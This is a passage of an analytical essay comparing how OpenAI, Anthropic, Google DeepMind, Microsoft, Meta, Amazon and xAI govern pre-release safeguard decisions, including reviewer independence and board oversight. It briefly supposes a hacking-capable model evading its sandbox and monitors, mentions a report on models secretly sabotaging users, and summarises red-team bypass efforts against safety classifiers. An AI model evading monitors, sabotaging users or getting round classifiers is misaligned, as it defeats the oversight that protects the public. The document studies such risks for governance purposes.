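OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published the month after the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive, put the board in a stronger position. The SAG's recommendations went to leadership and the board at the same time, according to Sumability's short summary, *OpenAI Forms Safety Board to Assess AI Risks, Can Veto Risky Systems*. A dedicated Preparedness team evaluated the models and wrote the reports behind those recommendations, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). The appointment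 process has hardly changed since then. The chief executive already chose the SAG's members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a summary from the time.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the reports | Preparedness team | OpenAI does not specify a team |
| Who appoints the SAG | Chief executive | Chief executive or a designee |
| Who receives its recommendation | Leadership and the board together | Leadership; the SSC can ask for reports |
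| Condition for release | Risk score of "medium" or lower after safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Board's power over the decision | Veto | Reversal |

When the SAG sends its recommendation to the chief executive and the directors at the same time, a chief executive who wants to overrule it knows that the directors already have the objection, and will probably want to explain the decision before they ask. Under version 2, the directors may have to suspect that there was an objection before they can ask about it.

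OpenAI had a good technical reason to change its condition for release. In 2023 it planned to score each model's risk again with the safeguards in place, and to release only models that scored "medium" or lower. It later called rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model flawed. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on a test made of them, but that shows little about what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Version 2 instead asks for evidence on each safeguard separately.

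In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented this as a stronger requirement for judging whether the risk has been sufficiently minimized. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the new structure more sensible, but objects that the safeguards sections mostly give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Both seem right, because OpenAI now asks for better evidence but sets a vaguer standard for that evidence to meet. The vaguer standard leaves more to the reviewers' judgement, and in the same revision OpenAI stopped sending their advice directly to the board.

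### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. According to a summary of the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk, and the company called the change streamlining before a stock market listing. Nobody appears to have lost a job. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relays the same report, so it is not separate confirmation.

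An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added this response on 18 August. The two sides agree that the work is now divided by subject among senior people, but disagree about whether the Preparedness team still exists.

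Which team the assessors belong to matters more than the label. If the person who assesses cyber risk moved into the group that builds the cyber safeguards, that person would learn about design choices sooner and know better where the weak points are. But the assessor would also be judging colleagues' work and taking assignments from the head of the group, who may have promised a launch date. It is unclear from public accounts which teams took the assessors in, and therefore how far this has happened. If they all report to Jain, as OpenAI says, they have some protection from the individual teams. They have less protection from the company's research side if, as Yeniçağ reported, the safety department now comes under a vice-president who is also responsible for research.

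Dividing the work by subject also makes it harder to spot risks that combine. In its framework, OpenAI gives the example of a model that is strong at hacking and can also work for long periods without direction. Such a model might get past the sandbox and the monitoring, and the company could then lose track of every other risk. The person responsible for biological risk may be counting on a monitor that the person responsible for cyber risk knows the model can evade. Constantin thinks no single team now has an overview of all the risks. According to OpenAI, Jain's department would have one. Otherwise the job falls to the SAG, a committee that needs somebody to do the analysis for it.

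OpenAI would not have breached its Preparedness Framework under either account of events. Version 2 of the framework does not mention the Preparedness team, so OpenAI could break up, rename or move the team without changing its published rules.

### Reviews before the release review

OpenAI's post of 18 November describes in more detail the reviews a model must now pass before employees use it and again before customers do. At each stage, the company asks whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access. During research, OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring because it knows less about how the model will behave. It also now trains frontier models without live internet access.

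OpenAI says only that these judgements "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Under version 2, the SAG assesses every release that the framework covers, so "may" would weaken review if it applied to the last stage. The word could also be loose drafting, or refer to the earlier stages, where the framework requires less. The rewritten framework should settle this. Until then, anyone assessing OpenAI could ask how many stage decisions the company made in the past year and how many the SAG saw.

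OpenAI has proposed a much firmer arrangement for training. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Before a run starts, staff would write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is safe enough. Several senior people would then review it, and each should have the power to veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The reviewers would include the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The executives in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance appraisals. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

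Individual vetoes protect against a biased reviewer much better than a committee whose chair decides. The research vice-president might be reviewing a run from their own department, but cannot override the head of safety's veto. If three reviewers work independently and each has a 50% chance of catching a serious flaw, at least one will catch it 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a single decision-maker. The advantage shrinks if all three hope for the same result, because they then tend to miss the same flaws. It is also unclear whether the chief executive could overrule a veto.

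The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover neither internal nor external deployment, and that OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" while it works on a framework to codify the practices. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure that the plan would be enough but thought full implementation would be a great improvement. OpenAI also intends the work of its embedded outside evaluators to complement the safety cases, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. For now, the head of safety would have a veto over a training run in a sandbox, but the SAG can only advise on a public launch.

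### How the SAG does on the three questions

Of the bank comparison's questions about incentives, competence and influence, the SAG does worst on incentives. A member who objects to a launch will need the executive who wanted it to reappoint them within a year. OpenAI has published no rule that protects members' pay or other jobs, and has not said whether they hold shares. Shares would give them a strong financial interest at the moment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off a stock market listing until next year. Nothing in the published rules makes it easier for members to accept a personal loss to stop a dangerous release, though they may well be willing to.

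The SAG's strength is probably its competence. Its members are senior insiders, they approve the descriptions of how harm could happen, and they can order almost any further investigation of a model's capabilities, including laboratory studies and tests by outside evaluators. They can also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, but because this is optional, they are most likely to do it when they already have doubts. An outside opinion would be more useful when the members all feel sure. The framework also does not guarantee a minimum time for the review.

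The SAG's written powers are weak, and its influence is hard to judge from the record. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns in internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, but the report doesn't include what the SAG recommended. The episode is good evidence that safety objections can stop a launch at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that the SAG can.

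### The case for an advisory body

OpenAI spends little of the framework defending its choice of an advisory committee over one with a veto, but the choice is reasonable. The chief executive accepts the residual risk and is also responsible for funding the safeguards. If a release goes badly, one identifiable person made the decision and cannot blame a committee. A committee with a veto might also face more pressure than one without, since the launch team would need to win over only its most persuadable members. Under British bank rules, someone other than the validators similarly approves a model. A veto also does not guarantee a good review, since JPMorgan's validators could have refused the VaR model and did not.

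Speed is the other argument. If staff discover on a Sunday that customers are using a model to attack hospitals, nobody should have to wait for a quorum before switching it off. OpenAI has a fast track for urgent SAG reviews, but even that might be too slow.

The argument from speed supports letting leadership stop or restrict a model without the SAG. It supports letting leadership launch one much less, because a launch can nearly always wait a few days. OpenAI's rule doesn't distinguish between the two. The company could keep a single accountable decision-maker and still require that person to send the SSC written reasons before launching without the SAG's advice or against it. The board would then learn of the disagreement in time to prevent the release.

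## Tracing the decision at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, decide together whether a risk assessment is good enough and what it means for releases. At OpenAI, by contrast, the people who review safeguards advise an executive, who makes the decision.

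Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest. The policy is voluntary, like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents.

### From draft to decision

The main document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers every model the public can use, and some internal models if they pose significantly greater risks than models in earlier reports. For each route to catastrophe, the authors set out what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. They then explain whether the benefits justify that risk. A report goes through four steps:

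1. Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report along with the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and settle any plans for release or further development that depend on it.
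4. Once they have approved the report, they promptly send it to the board with their decisions and the internal criticism. They send the same papers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a trust separate from the ordinary shareholders that elects some of the company's directors.

A strength of Anthropic's process is that the critics' comments stay with the report when it goes to the board. At OpenAI, by contrast, nobody has to tell the board committee that leadership rejected the reviewers' advice. But Anthropic does not say who the critics are or how it chooses them, and its rules would let the engineers who built a filter draft the section on how well that filter works.

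The board and the LTBT hear about the decision only after the executives have made it, and no rule requires Anthropic to delay a release until both bodies have read the papers. By the time a director finds a worrying comment in the file, customers may already have the model.

Anthropic also does not say what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. Both have to approve the report, so presumably either can block it. That would give the RSO more formal power than OpenAI's whole Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear how freely an RSO could use that power, because the policy does not specify who appoints the RSO, for how long, or who can remove them.

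### When the argument rests on competitors

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must approve a Risk Report themselves when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the risk that Anthropic's models add to the risk already posed by other developers' models.

Suppose tests show that a new Anthropic model would give a would-be attacker real help, but that two rival models already on sale would give the same help. Anthropic could argue that its release adds almost no risk because the attacker can go elsewhere, and it may well be right. But each of the three companies can make this argument about the other two, and if they all rely on it, none of them improves its safeguards.

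If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead even partly by comparing itself with competitors, the report must also cover what it knows about their safeguards, how the comparison affected its assessment, and what it has done to warn the public. The board and the LTBT need to approve the decision only if the comparison plays a "major role", so the company could publish a comparison, treat it as minor, and leave the decision with the two executives. Anthropic does not say who judges whether the role is major. Presumably the chief executive and the RSO do, at least at first, which means they would be judging whether they can decide alone.

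### One officer, six duties

The policy lists six duties for the RSO and says there may be others:

- proposing changes to the policy
- approving relevant decisions to develop or release models, based on the risk assessments
- checking that major contracts are consistent with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports that someone has broken the policy
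- deciding what the policy means when its wording is unclear

Each duty makes sense separately, but together they leave the RSO judging their own work. If skilled testers need 60 hours to get past a filter that is supposed to be hard to bypass, the RSO, who also oversaw the filter's budget, decides whether 60 hours counts as hard and then helps decide whether to release the model. An employee who thinks the release broke the policy may end up complaining to the RSO. The RSO can also propose a different rule if the current one proves awkward.

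There are arguments for combining the jobs. The person who judges the safeguards can also get them funded, as with OpenAI's chief executive. A small company may also have few people who understand the whole system, but this argument weakens as the company grows, and Anthropic cites its own growth as a reason for limiting who sees its full reports. British bank rules separate validation from both model-building and approval.

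The RSOs Anthropic has named also had senior jobs in building its models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, was chief technology officer. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, succeeded him as RSO in October 2024, according to the announcement *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a change since, so Kaplan is probably still the RSO. A chief science officer has a professional interest in the models' success, and a co-founder presumably owns shares.

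The people who write the rules are also close to those who apply them. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky was working on the policy and reporting to Kaplan. Karnofsky later led the development of version 3.0, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario is the chief executive. None of this shows that anyone judged a risk dishonestly. But Anthropic will not accept an outside reviewer who has a family tie to anyone at the company or a financial interest in it, and the policy contains no similar rule for the insiders who make the decision.

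### From a report on each model to a report on all of them

Until February 2026, Anthropic tied its reviews more closely to individual models. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, required full testing of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested. One trigger was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Another was six months' worth of improvements made after the main training.

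Staff then argued in a Capability Report that the model was safely below the thresholds for dangerous abilities. If they could not make that case, the company had to put stronger safeguards in place and show in a Safeguards Report that the safeguards met the required standard.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a report | A notably more capable model | The calendar, plus a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model |
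| What the chief executive and RSO decide | Whether the model is below the thresholds or, if not, whether the safeguards meet the standard | Whether the risk assessment is adequate, and what should follow from it |
| If safeguards fall short | Restrict release and further scaling | No automatic restriction, except in certain situations involving competitors |
| Use of internal criticism | Mainly to improve later reports; "likely" before high-stakes decisions | Sent to the decision-makers before they decide |
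| When the board and LTBT hear | Before the company goes ahead | After approval |

The newer version is better on internal criticism, which the decision-makers now always see in time, but weaker on nearly everything else in the table. In 2025, the executives had to say whether the safeguards met a standard. Now they weigh the risk against the benefits, and a Risk Report could in principle describe a serious risk and still support a release.

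The new timetable also leaves gaps. A Risk Report only has to cover models that were in use on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date could go about seven months without being covered, since the current report may take a month to appear and the next may come six months later. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. But Anthropic itself judges whether a model meets that threshold, and the policy does not apply the four steps to this analysis.

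A change to the safeguards alone does not require a separate analysis. If Anthropic loosened a filter on an existing model because customers complained, it would generally report the change in the next Risk Report. It does promise to make a strong attempt to stop lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. The RSO must also still approve "relevant" release decisions, so review before release remains, but Anthropic promises much less about how it will happen.

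Some of the reasons for the change are good. Anthropic had already found that testing every three months pushed teams towards frequent tests rather than better ones. Periodic reports also cover models that only staff can use, and assess whether earlier decisions to use them internally still seem reasonable. Williams and Freund consider both the coverage of internal models and the published reasoning improvements.

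The old thresholds also gave the company an incentive not to say it had reached one, because doing so could force it to add very costly safeguards or even pause. The bias this creates does the most damage when the test is subjective. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

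The main reason for the rewrite was competition. Anthropic now argues that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, the world could end up less safe. It still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that all competitors who will soon have one can show that their own risks are contained. Williams and Freund think that dropping the broader commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they prefer the change to a promise that the company would not have kept.

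### The ASL-3 decision of May 2025

The best-documented safeguards decision under the old rules was Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These are meant to stop people from using a model to help make weapons of mass destruction and from stealing the model itself.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections but could not rule it out, so it applied them as a precaution while testing continued. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, because a developer can apply safeguards before settling disagreements about the model's abilities.

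The policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interpreted this as requiring the company to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in them. The report acknowledged that the standard could be read as requiring wider coverage or more certainty, but rejected that reading partly because the burden would be out of proportion to the benefit. Anthropic's interpretation may be right, but the company was deciding how demanding the standard was while arguing that it had met it, and the policy gave the same officer responsibility for both the interpretation and the approval.

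The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. Anthropic had run a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Anthropic estimated that the four spent about 50 hours each on average, and that none spent less than 33.

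The challenge produced useful evidence, but it tested earlier classifiers. The classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warned that they might therefore be easier to get past. Its staff and outside partners also tested near-final versions and found a few potentially effective ways around them, which Anthropic said it had fixes for. A good internal critic would have asked how much of the challenge result still applied after the classifiers changed.

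Anthropic's public accounts do not make clear whether anybody did. They describe the tests in detail but do not seem to name the colleagues who criticised the Safeguards Report or state their objections. The company says outside auditors suggested important improvements to an early design for the security half of ASL-3.

Anthropic changed the security standard itself in the month of the launch. On 14 May 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to guard against. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on the few employees who could steal a model. That is plausible, but under the policy, the chief executive and the RSO propose such changes and then decide whether the company meets the standard. The only formal check between those two steps is the board's approval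 of the change.

Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* is a clearer example of internal criticism from the same year. It examined the risk that Anthropic's models might secretly undermine the people using them. Anthropic published it with reviews by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic largely agreed with the reviews but did not accept every point. It said that more time might have settled some of the disagreements, but that it preferred not to wait. This is good evidence that Anthropic staff can criticise an assessment in writing and in public, but it does not show what happens when their criticism would delay a launch.

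### Breaches that Anthropic has admitted

In October 2024, after the policy's first year, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of its rules:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the specified tests of how well a model works on its own without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- It left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so the tests may have understated what the model could do.
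- It did not design the tests in one area to show that the model was a safe distance below the threshold, as the policy required.

Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques are more worrying because a test that understates a model's abilities can make weak safeguards look sufficient.

In response, Anthropic promised to track missing techniques more carefully and changed the policy to address the other three. Among other things, it doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the specific safety margin, which it said nobody could yet measure with confidence. These may be sensible corrections to rules written before anyone had tried to follow them. But Anthropic itself found the breaches, judged how serious they were, and rewrote the rules it had broken. It has since promised a roughly yearly outside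 check on whether it follows its procedures.

### Checks on the RSO

Anthropic promises to show the final, unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version to all staff with ordinary clearance. Before July 2026, all those staff were supposed to get the unredacted version. The company says some material is now too sensitive to share so widely.

Two hundred readers can still make it hard to hide a bad argument, especially if they include people who work on the safeguards. But the policy doesn't say who picks the readers, and it entitles them to see only the final report. Someone who spots a mistake at that point has to ask two executives to reverse a decision, which is harder than asking them to reconsider a draft.

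Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. The people who can receive these reports must include at least one executive who does not report to the RSO and, for complaints about the RSO's conduct, at least one board member. Anthropic promises to protect employees from retaliation and to update the board on complaints every quarter. It must tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

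These routes are better than a single mailbox run by the RSO, but their main limit is that they exist for breaches. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes in its analysis that the complaints procedure is not a complete whistleblowing policy. If the chief executive and the RSO follow every step and still approve weak safeguards, they may have broken no rule, and an employee who thinks they were wrong has no breach to report. In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised a way for staff to raise concerns about how risky its models were overall, but version 3.4 does not repeat that promise.

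The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most independent check inside Anthropic's structure. The company must brief it regularly on model training, test results and safeguards, and must consult it on changes to the policy. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of outside reviewers. But the policy gives the trust no power to stop a release unless a case relies heavily on comparison with competitors.

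Its independence also depends on the trustees. Tino Cuéllar, a law professor and former judge, joined the trust in January 2026 and has since stepped down to work for Anthropic, the company announced. He left before taking the job, and there is no sign that the prospect of working there affected his work as a trustee. But trustees who might want a job at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. A waiting period of a year or two before former trustees could work there would reduce that worry.

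The board is less separate from the decision than the trust is. Dario and Daniela Amodei were both directors as of February 2026 (Chowdhry, 2026, *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors*), so by the time the board receives a Risk Report, one of its members has already approved it.

### Incentives, competence and influence

The RSO does badly on the bank test's question about incentives. The known holders of the post were founders and senior executives whose main work was building what they had to judge, and Anthropic has published nothing that would protect the pay or position of an RSO who blocked a launch. OpenAI's reviewers have a similar problem, but it matters more for the RSO, who shares the final decision.

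Competence is much less of a concern. A chief science officer can follow the technical arguments, and Anthropic's specialists and outside experts can supply any knowledge the officer lacks. But the policy sets no minimum time for colleagues to criticise a draft, and JPMorgan's validators approved a flawed model after pressure to hurry.

Influence is harder to judge because it is split between the RSO and the colleagues who criticise the draft. The RSO has considerable formal influence. The colleagues have no vote, but they are probably more independent than the RSO, and their comments have to reach the executives, the board and the LTBT. To judge whether Anthropic's review works, we should ask how often their criticism led the company to strengthen a safeguard or delay a model. The 2025 pilot shows that they can disagree openly, and the ASL-3 decision shows that the company will add safeguards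 before it is sure it needs them, but neither shows a critic stopping a release that the executives wanted.

### Why the executives decide

Anthropic does not directly explain in the policy why two executives should have the final say. The closest it comes is to say that outside review has no well-established organisations or procedures, and that it is treating such review as an experiment. In 2024, it stopped asking the board to approve its tests in advance because the best tests changed too often for this to be practical.

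Both points are fair, but neither shows that the board shouldn't make the decision. A shortage of outside reviewers is a reason not to give them the decision and has no bearing on whether the board should make it. Directors may be poorly placed to approve tests that change constantly, but they could still vote on a finished report. Anthropic accepts this when the argument relies heavily on competitors, requiring approval from both the board and the LTBT.

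The company also seems to see the present arrangement as second best, since it writes that the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. Until such bodies exist, Williams and Freund suggest, Anthropic could require board approval to release any model above a certain level of capability. They argue that this would place little burden on the company and make it meaningfully more accountable.

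A board vote would take some time, and directors who know less about the models than Kaplan does might simply follow his advice. But it would show the critics' comments to people who had not yet made up their minds and could still stop the release. The smallest useful change would be to restore the version 2.2 rule that the board and the LTBT see the papers before the company goes ahead.

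## Tracing the decision at other developers

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI publish much less than OpenAI or Anthropic about who approves their safeguards. Each promises, in a safety framework comparable to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, to judge a model's risks before release. At Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, senior executives make that judgement. Google DeepMind assigns it to a review body that its framework does not name, and xAI's rules for accepting risk do not specify who makes the judgement.

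### Google DeepMind's review forum

Google DeepMind published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, in April 2026. When tests show that a model could contribute to severe harm without safeguards, staff develop and test safeguards and write a safety case. The company releases the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the residual risk. The same function must also approve high-risk uses inside Google of models that could greatly speed up AI research or evade human oversight.

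The framework does not identify this function or say who appoints its members, who writes the safety case or who could reverse the decision. The governance section is a single paragraph about clearly defined responsibilities, reviews and "escalation procedures". The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin, which is fair because a reader can't tell whether the function is a committee or one person.

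Google (2026), a general report on responsible AI, gives more detail. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. An AGI Futures Council, which includes senior Google managers and directors of its parent company Alphabet, complements the launch forums. The Launch Review forum is probably the unnamed function, or one of several. It therefore seems to serve as a review council, but Google DeepMind has not written it into its safety policy and could replace it without changing the policy.

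The decision now covers more deployments. Version 2.0, announced in Google DeepMind (2025), required a "corporate governance body" to approve the safety case before a model became generally available. Version 3.1 requires approval before any external deployment, including small private ones, although the function can let a low-risk trial go ahead without a full capability assessment.

Google DeepMind's reviewers may also consider marginal risk by comparing a model with rivals' models, as Anthropic allows. Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve a decision that relies heavily on this comparison, but Google DeepMind's framework has no equivalent rule.

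### Microsoft's executive officers

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is separate from the OpenAI document of the same title. Under Microsoft's policy, staff rate a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and the company must bring any high or critical rating down to medium or lower before release. The executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme then receive the test results and a recommendation, which must include arguments that the safeguards have reduced the risk far enough, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers will get the model in a secure and trustworthy form.

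Microsoft's officers or their delegates make the final decision and must also judge whether the recommendation is a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do and reduce its risks. This duty is useful because staff might have presented the evidence too favorably. But Microsoft does not say who writes the recommendation, and it does not require anyone independent to check the evidence before the officers see it. An officer who suspected that a test was weak would have to find the weakness in the paperwork or order more work.

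Microsoft's one explicit rule on separation from the model development team is that internal experts independent of that team decide whether to involve outside evaluators. This prevents the developers from keeping outside evaluators away, though it does not guarantee that those evaluators see everything. The rule would be more valuable if it also required independence from whoever recommends release.

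The officers run a governance programme, so they are probably further from the launch team than the decision-makers at Meta, described below. The arrangement is also subject to internal audit and board oversight. But Microsoft gives no procedure for the board to reverse a release, and the phrase "or their delegates" could allow someone closer to the product to decide. Microsoft is also still working out what level of risk to accept for two of the five risks the officers judge: loss of human control and large-scale manipulation.

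### The board Microsoft shared with OpenAI

Microsoft does not mention a deployment board in its current framework and describes only a "central pre-release oversight process" in its latest transparency report on responsible AI. People associate the company with the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft described that board to the British government before the 2023 AI safety summit, according to the summary in AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*.

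Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", according to the statement quoted in Futurum Group's *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*. One advantage of a joint board is that an OpenAI employee who objects to a Microsoft product is not objecting to their own boss's launch. Still, both companies earned money from the same models, so neither was a disinterested judge of the other.

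In June 2024 The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's models. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

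The tests gave real users an unreleased model, and a board can't review a model that nobody brings to it. The tests were small, though, and a company could honestly believe that a trial on a fraction of users is not yet a release. OpenAI's current rules handle this better on paper, because its Safety Advisory Group decides whether doubtful cases need review. It is unclear whether the joint board still meets.

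### Meta's chief AI officer

Meta published the second version of its framework on 8 April 2026 and announced it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives the release decision to two people, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. One passage allows either of them to approve a model, while another requires the chief AI officer's approval. Under either passage, the director cannot block a launch that the chief AI officer wants.

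The director is responsible for the risk assessment and the public report on it, and works under the chief AI officer, who must ensure the director has enough staff, money and computing power. That requirement is welcome, but the officer responsible for those resources is also the person whose plans the director may need to oppose.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made Alexandr Wang chief AI officer in 2025 and put him in charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which built the company's Muse Spark models. The two men rebuilt the AI team "from the ground up", according to Fortune (2026). So the executive with the final say on the safeguards also leads the group that wants to release the model. OpenAI's chief executive has a similar but milder conflict of interest, because the chief executive is also responsible for other products and departments.

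Meta's rule on who reviews the assessment of residual risk is the weakest part of its process. The standard reviewers are the "relevant research and/or product teams", the people who built the model or plan to sell it. A multidisciplinary group joins them only "as needed". The old American bank guidance called for an independent critic as well.

The release of Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026 shows how much of this reaches the public. Meta's preparedness and alignment staff at Superintelligence Labs wrote the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) with the company's AI security team. They found that, without safeguards, the model reached Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and they could not rule out that it also reached the threshold for cyberattacks. They concluded that the safeguards reduced both risks to "moderate or lower", and Meta released the model.

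The report is more than 110 pages long and contains a lot of evidence. In one test, attempts to get help with catastrophic cyber misuse succeeded 3.9% of the time against the model without its outer filters, compared with 18.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 3.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Somebody then had to judge whether the filters made up for the attacks that still worked. In the introduction, the staff promise to describe the governance process behind the release, but the governance section is one paragraph that refers to the framework. That paragraph omits who approved the model and whether any reviewer objected.

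Meta has some checks outside this chain of command. An internal governance function periodically reviews how the company manages risk, and the board oversees compliance. Meta is also developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. All reports will eventually reach the governance function, the chief AI officer and the director, so a complaint about either executive would reach that executive. Anthropic, by contrast, promises that employees can take complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct to a board member.

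### Meta's automated risk reviews

In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews. These reviews assess whether changes to apps like Instagram could cause harms such as loss of privacy. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of conditions to meet before launch. Meta responded that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated issues. But according to NPR, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety.

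Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation that October as automated checks took over more of the work, according to press reports. In its 2026 framework, Meta describes a mandatory risk review for launches across the company but does not say how much of it is automated. It assigns the release decision for its most advanced models to the two executives. The 2025 plan is therefore not evidence that software now approves safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

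Automation removes one source of bias, a reviewer's concern about being promoted. But the product team still answers the questionnaire, so it controls much of the information the system uses. The process also depends on sorting cases correctly by risk. If a company ran 10,000 reviews a year, automated 9,000 of them, and had wrongly classed 1% of those as low-risk, 90 risky changes would reach users before anyone had reviewed them. These figures are hypothetical, but a company could measure its real error rate by having people recheck a random sample.

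### Amazon and xAI

Amazon's 2025 *Frontier Model Safety Framework* separates tests of a model's most dangerous capabilities from tests of whether the safeguards work. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the testers report to the senior vice-president for the model development team, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and uses the safeguard tests to decide whether to launch.

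Sending the report to security staff and lawyers as well as the head of development makes it harder for one executive to suppress it. But Amazon does not say where the testers sit in the company, or whether the head of development is among the leaders who make the final decision. The special report is required only when a model crosses a threshold. If the testers narrowly miss a dangerous ability, the result goes through the ordinary launch process, and the executives may never hear any debate about whether the test was hard enough.

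xAI (2026) has a framework that took effect on 30 June. The company appoints "risk owners" who are responsible for reducing particular risks and watching for incidents, though it does not name them. Having an owner makes it clear whose job it is to fix a failing filter. But this is first-line work, and an owner who also judged whether the filter was adequate would be reviewing their own work.

xAI does not give the owners that decision in its rules for accepting risk. It promises to release a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", based on an overall judgement of the evidence, without saying whose judgement it is. It carries out a full risk assessment at least once a year. The release of an updated model may prompt a smaller evaluation, but the wording does not guarantee one.

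### How common separation is

The table shows the current arrangements. "Not disclosed" means that the company's safety framework does not include the answer. The entries for xAI cover only its rules for assessing and accepting risk.

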